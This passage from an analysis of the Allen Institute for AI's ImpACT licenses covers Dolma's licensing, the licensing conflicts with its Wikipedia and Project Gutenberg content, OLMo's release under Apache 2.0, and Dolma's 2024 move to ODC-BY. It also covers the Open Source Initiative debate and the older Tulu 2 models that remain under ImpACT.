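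As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms, despite plenty of opportunities. People have used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which its license would almost certainly forbid. San Francisco's city attorney, not a model developer, sued the operators of websites that produced such images from open models. Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting unauthorized copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

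Defenders of these licenses can reply that a term can change behavior even if a court wouldn't enforce it. Henderson and Lemley accept much of this. A company may follow a doubtful term because even winning a lawsuit would be expensive, and they cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel obliged to keep contracts that the law wouldn't enforce. The Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* describes the license as an attempt to "do what ethical guidelines fail to do". Even a license of doubtful force could lead to more openness if a worried developer would otherwise release nothing.

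AI2's public notice should add to the pressure on organizations with reputations to protect. But Henderson and Lemley worry that honest researchers will take the terms more seriously than bad actors do. Llama 3.2's terms, for example, forbid removing safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research. ImpACT has no such rule, so a researcher could remove a model's safeguards to study the result. However, its ban on military surveillance also covers "any research or development relating to" it, which might deter someone from studying how an army could misuse a model.

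Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. They acknowledge that a license can sometimes forbid more than a law can, because the First Amendment may prevent the government from banning some hate speech and disinformation that a developer could prohibit by contract. AI2 made little use of this freedom. Exhibit A doesn't mention hate speech, and it mentions misinformation only as one of the risks that automated decision-making needs safeguards against.

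## Dolma under the license and the move to ODC-BY

Dolma was the main test of the licenses. AI2 released the corpus in August 2023 as a medium-risk artifact, so anyone could download it after filling in a form, but nobody could repost it unchanged.

Soldaini and colleagues come closest to explaining the rating when they discuss personal information. They present the license as one protection for people whose details are in the corpus, because it limits what users can do with the data. But none of the license's bans is specifically about personal information. Someone who searched Dolma for home addresses would break the license only by breaking the law or by doing it for a listed purpose, such as military surveillance. The AI Pubs RAIL licenses offer more protection here because they forbid harmful uses of personal information. Soldaini and colleagues also write that the license prohibits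 uses that "might be deemed discriminatory". It bans predicting who will commit a crime, which can be discriminatory, but it has no general rule against discrimination.

Another restriction probably went further than AI2 intended. Version 1.0 of the medium-risk license (preserved in maike8888's proposed changes to Dolma's files) bans fully automated decision-making, without the exception for users with safeguards that AI2 wrote into version 2.0 of the other licenses. Read literally, it bars a company from using Dolma to build a spam filter that sorts messages by itself.

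### Reception

Press coverage was mostly favorable but sometimes inaccurate about the terms. McKay, in *Allen Institute Unveils Dolma, Largest Open Training Dataset for Large Language Models*, counted the license among Dolma's strengths and thought it balanced easy access against the risks of distributing so much data. McKay also wrote that users could download Dolma "once approved", although approval was automatic. Voicebot's *Allen Institute for AI Releases Largest Open Text Dataset Ever* reported that AI2 had removed all personal information, but AI2 claimed to have removed only the kinds it could reliably detect. Anyone who believed the article would have had no reason to use AI2's removal form.

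The Decoder's *AI2 releases Dolma, the largest open-source dataset for LLMs* reported that other critics found too many clauses in the license and considered Dolma open but not open source. They were right that it wasn't open source, though not because of the number of clauses. The ban on reposting Dolma would have disqualified it even if AI2 had deleted every forbidden use.

### Licensing other people's text

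A Hugging Face user asked a more awkward question, which was whether AI2 had the right to put some of this text under ImpACT at all. In hac541309, in *Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc*, the examples are Wikipedia, which has a share-alike license, and Project Gutenberg, a library of books that are mostly in the public domain. Soldaini and colleagues list these sources and terms for the first version of Dolma:

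| Source | Tokens (billions) | Terms of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 2,415 | Common Crawl's terms of use |
| The Stack (computer code) | 430 | Various permissive licenses |
| C4 (web pages) | 175 | ODC-BY |
| peS2o (academic papers) | 57 | ODC-BY |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | 4.8 | No US copyright |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.6 | CC BY-SA 4.0, a share-alike license |

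A share-alike license lets anyone reuse a text, but people who adapt it must offer their version on the same terms. They also can't add conditions that take away the freedoms the license grants. ImpACT forbids reposting the corpus and using it for military surveillance, both of which a share-alike license allows, so AI2 couldn't put a Wikipedia article itself under ImpACT.

AI2 could still license its own contribution, which was choosing, cleaning and arranging the documents, and leave each article under Wikipedia's terms. But the medium-risk license doesn't make this distinction. It mentions the rights of AI2 "and its licensors", which acknowledges that other people own parts of the material, but its ban on distributing the artifact makes no exception for any of the contents. A careful user might conclude that they couldn't repost a Wikipedia article found in Dolma, even though they could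 post the same article if they downloaded it from Wikipedia.

Project Gutenberg's books are in the public domain in the United States, and hac541309 quoted the library's warning that improving a public-domain text doesn't create a new copyright. But AI2 required a copyright notice, so a lab that published only the Gutenberg books from Dolma would have had to attach a line naming AI2 as copyright holder.

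The original poster asked only for clarity and said they weren't accusing AI2 of infringement. A follow-up comment did accuse AI2, and quoted a US law that allows a fine of up to $2,500 for a fraudulent copyright notice. Citing that law went too far, because it requires fraudulent intent and nothing suggests that AI2 had any. AI2 could also argue that its notice covered only the compilation. But AI2 could easily have written that into the license, and no reply from AI2 appears under the question.

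Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg together supplied less than 0.3% of Dolma's tokens, while Common Crawl supplied 78%. Most of the people who wrote the Common Crawl pages never gave anyone a license to copy them. AI2 may not have needed one if copying text to train models is fair use under US copyright law, but it couldn't pass on rights it didn't have. A compiler's license governs only the compiler's own rights and the promises its users make. A user who wants to republish the documents still has to check what their authors allow.

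### OLMo under Apache 2.0

In February 2024, AI2 released the first OLMo models, four versions with 7 billion parameters and one with 1 billion. According to Ai2's *OLMo*, the weights, the code and more than 500 intermediate checkpoints for each base model came under Apache 2.0, while Dolma stayed under ImpACT. Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo at AI2, called the combination "close to" open source in the newsletter Interconnects and said the term's meaning was still being debated.

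AI2 released OLMo, its most important model, under Apache 2.0 even though it had originally designed ImpACT for OLMo, as GeekWire reported. Even the low-risk ImpACT license would have forbidden military and policing uses of the model, which Apache 2.0 allows. AI2 didn't explain the choice in its launch post. One likely reason is that researchers and companies already knew Apache 2.0 and could use OLMo without asking a lawyer to review a new license.

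AI2 could do this because its license bound only the people who received Dolma from it. An outside lab that followed AI2's summary of the license would have had to pass the use-based restrictions on to its users, so it couldn't have released its model under plain Apache 2.0, even if the model was identical to AI2's. To release it without those restrictions, the lab would have had to risk relying on the narrower legal text.

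The arrangement also did little to prevent misuse. Someone who wanted to run undisclosed bots could download OLMo and do so without breaking any AI2 license. Training a new model on Dolma for the same purpose would have been far more expensive, since AI2 trained each OLMo model on at least 2 trillion tokens. The restrictions therefore mainly affected people with the money and skill to train their own models.

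One could reasonably treat the data more cautiously than the model, because Dolma contains people's words verbatim, while a model trained on it can reproduce only some of them. This difference would justify limits on copying the corpus, particularly if AI2 wanted to delete personal details later. It doesn't justify forbidding undisclosed machine-generated text in the data license while allowing it in the model license.

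### The switch in April 2024

AI2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY on April 15, 2024. In its announcement, AI2 said researchers had used the corpus in ways it hadn't expected. Some were trying to predict what data companies had used to train closed models, while others were training multilingual models or testing methods that needed less computing power. AI2 concluded from their feedback that this work required "a more flexible license".

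None of these projects was a forbidden use. A researcher could compare Dolma with a closed model's output internally and publish the findings without filing a report. The multilingual projects probably had more trouble. A lab that combined Dolma with text in other languages and published the result would have had to put AI2's restrictions on the new dataset, and those restrictions might have conflicted with the licenses on the other text. AI2 doesn't say which terms caused problems, so it is hard to tell whether users objected to the restrictions, the reports or the ban on sharing copies.

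When AI2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, it dropped the restrictions on use and the reporting requirement along with the ban on sharing. If the ban had been the only problem, AI2 could have lowered Dolma's rating to low risk instead. It didn't claim that Dolma had become safer, and it acknowledged that its tools for removing personal information and hateful content were imperfect. This suggests AI2 had changed its mind about the license more than about the risk.

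ODC-BY lets people copy, change and redistribute a database for any purpose if they credit the source. It also handles hac541309's question better than ImpACT did, because it expressly covers the database and not the individual contents. A copy of AI2's dataset card on Hugging Face adds that users are bound by the licenses and terms of the original sources. That is a more honest description of what AI2 can offer, but nobody could check those terms by hand for the 2.5 billion documents in the version of Dolma that AI2 released that week.

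AI2's explanation of the new license doesn't quite match the license text. AI2 told users in its announcement that a derivative needs an attribution notice but doesn't have to be under ODC-BY. The license applies that rule to a "produced work" made from the data, such as a text or an image, but anyone who publishes a new database containing a substantial part of Dolma must do so under ODC-BY and can't add further restrictions. AI2 seems to have applied the rule for produced works to all derivatives.

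The difference may not matter much for a model, since weights aren't obviously a database. It matters more for a lab that publishes a filtered copy of Dolma, because the license would require the lab to use ODC-BY, while AI2's announcement says the lab can choose. AI2 would have a hard time suing someone for following its public advice, but the lab's users might still want to know which terms apply.

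People who had downloaded Dolma under ImpACT could use it under ODC-BY without downloading it again. They could also change the license on derivatives they had already released, but AI2 didn't require them to. If a lab left its license unchanged, its terms could keep forbidding the uses on AI2's list long after AI2 had stopped. The announcement doesn't mention Derivative Impact Reports, so it is unclear whether AI2 expected people to keep updating the ones they had filed.

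The switch is difficult to reverse. AI2 could revoke an ImpACT license, but ODC-BY stays in force for people who comply with it, even if the owner later releases the database under different terms. AI2 could put a future version of Dolma under stricter terms, but it could not do the same to copies already in circulation. Two days after the switch, AI2 released Dolma 1.7, which VentureBeat's *AI2's open source OLMo model gets a more diversified dataset* describes as a 2.3-trillion-token corpus with a wider range of sources.

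### Whether OLMo became open source

The new license soon came up at the Open Source Initiative, which was drafting a definition of open source AI. Participants in its forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* disagreed about whether developers should have to release their training data or only describe it in detail. One participant pointed out that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source AI from some obligations, which gave the open-source label practical value.

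The user spotaws argued that OLMo should fail either test because Dolma's license had significant use restrictions. Another user, nick, replied that AI2 had just changed the license and that OLMo now likely met the draft definition. juliaferraioli, who started the thread, wanted a stricter rule that required the data itself, and agreed that OLMo would now pass that too.

OLMo had apparently passed a preliminary review under the draft before anyone in the thread mentioned ODC-BY. The draft called for information about the data, which AI2 had published from the start, so the switch to ODC-BY mattered most to people who thought the draft was too weak.

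One participant still objected that Dolma used material in ways the material's licenses didn't allow, since AI2 hadn't checked the license of everything in C4. They compared Dolma to the Pile, an earlier public training dataset that its hosts took down after a copyright complaint. This is the same problem as with Wikipedia, on a much larger scale, and changing the license on the compilation couldn't solve it. Lambert largely conceded the point in Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI*, writing that only some of Dolma is clear of questions about copyright and personal data.

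The alternative is to choose documents by their licenses. AI2 later helped build the Common Pile, which The Decoder calls the first large text dataset made entirely from openly licensed sources. It contains 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents and court rulings. This approach addresses the forum objection directly but leaves out most of the web.

### What remains under ImpACT

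AI2 also used the licenses for smaller releases. Hugging Face listed Kaleido, a model that identifies the values and duties at stake in a situation, as medium risk in July 2024. It listed AboutMe, a dataset, as low risk in November 2024. In January 2025, it listed Paloma, a benchmark for how well models predict text from different domains, as low risk apart from some subsets.

WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and ChatGPT, seems to have moved to ODC-BY as Dolma did. AI2 first released it under ImpACT, but the directory Empirical Economics of AI now lists it under ODC-BY in its entry *WildChat*. The directory is still checking its entries, so this is weak evidence. If the listing is right, AI2 removed its use restrictions from a dataset that seems at least as sensitive as Dolma, because it includes each user's state, country and hashed IP address.

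The clearest examples of models still under an ImpACT license are the Tulu 2 models, which AI2 made in 2023 by training Meta's Llama 2 models to follow instructions. AI2 put the instruction data under ODC-BY and the finished models under the low-risk ImpACT license, the opposite of what it did with OLMo. The files for the largest model, Ai2's *tulu-2-dpo-70b* (2023), also include the Llama 2 license. Anyone who uses the model has to follow both licenses, including Meta's ban on using it to improve other language models.

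AI2 kept using an ImpACT license for some models after it moved Dolma to ODC-BY. In May 2024, a month after the switch, it accepted *add license*, a change from an outside user, chujiezheng, that put the low-risk label on the page of a smaller Tulu 2 model. AI2 still supplied version 1.0 of the low-risk license with that model in May 2026. The OSAI Index's *Codetulu* entry, from November 2025, lists the same license for a related coding model and notes that the Open Source Initiative hasn't approved it. Soldaini and colleagues still offered Dolma under ODC-BY in July 2026.

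AI2 does not appear to have released anything under the high-risk license, though it revised the license's text in January 2024. No completed Derivative Impact Report is readily available either. Some may exist, since users could post them in any public repository, but they do little for transparency if researchers can't find them.

No outside organization seems to have adopted the licenses for its own work either. The closest case is another change by chujiezheng, who added the low-risk label to a personal copy of AI2's Tulu 2 model. The license required that user to keep AI2's terms on the copy, so this wasn't a choice to use ImpACT for new work.

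The known ImpACT releases all date from the project's first years. AI2 now lists Olmo, Molmo and OlmoEarth as its main model families, without giving their licenses. The Tulu 2 label therefore shows that ImpACT still governs some older models, but it doesn't show that AI2 still chooses the license for new ones.
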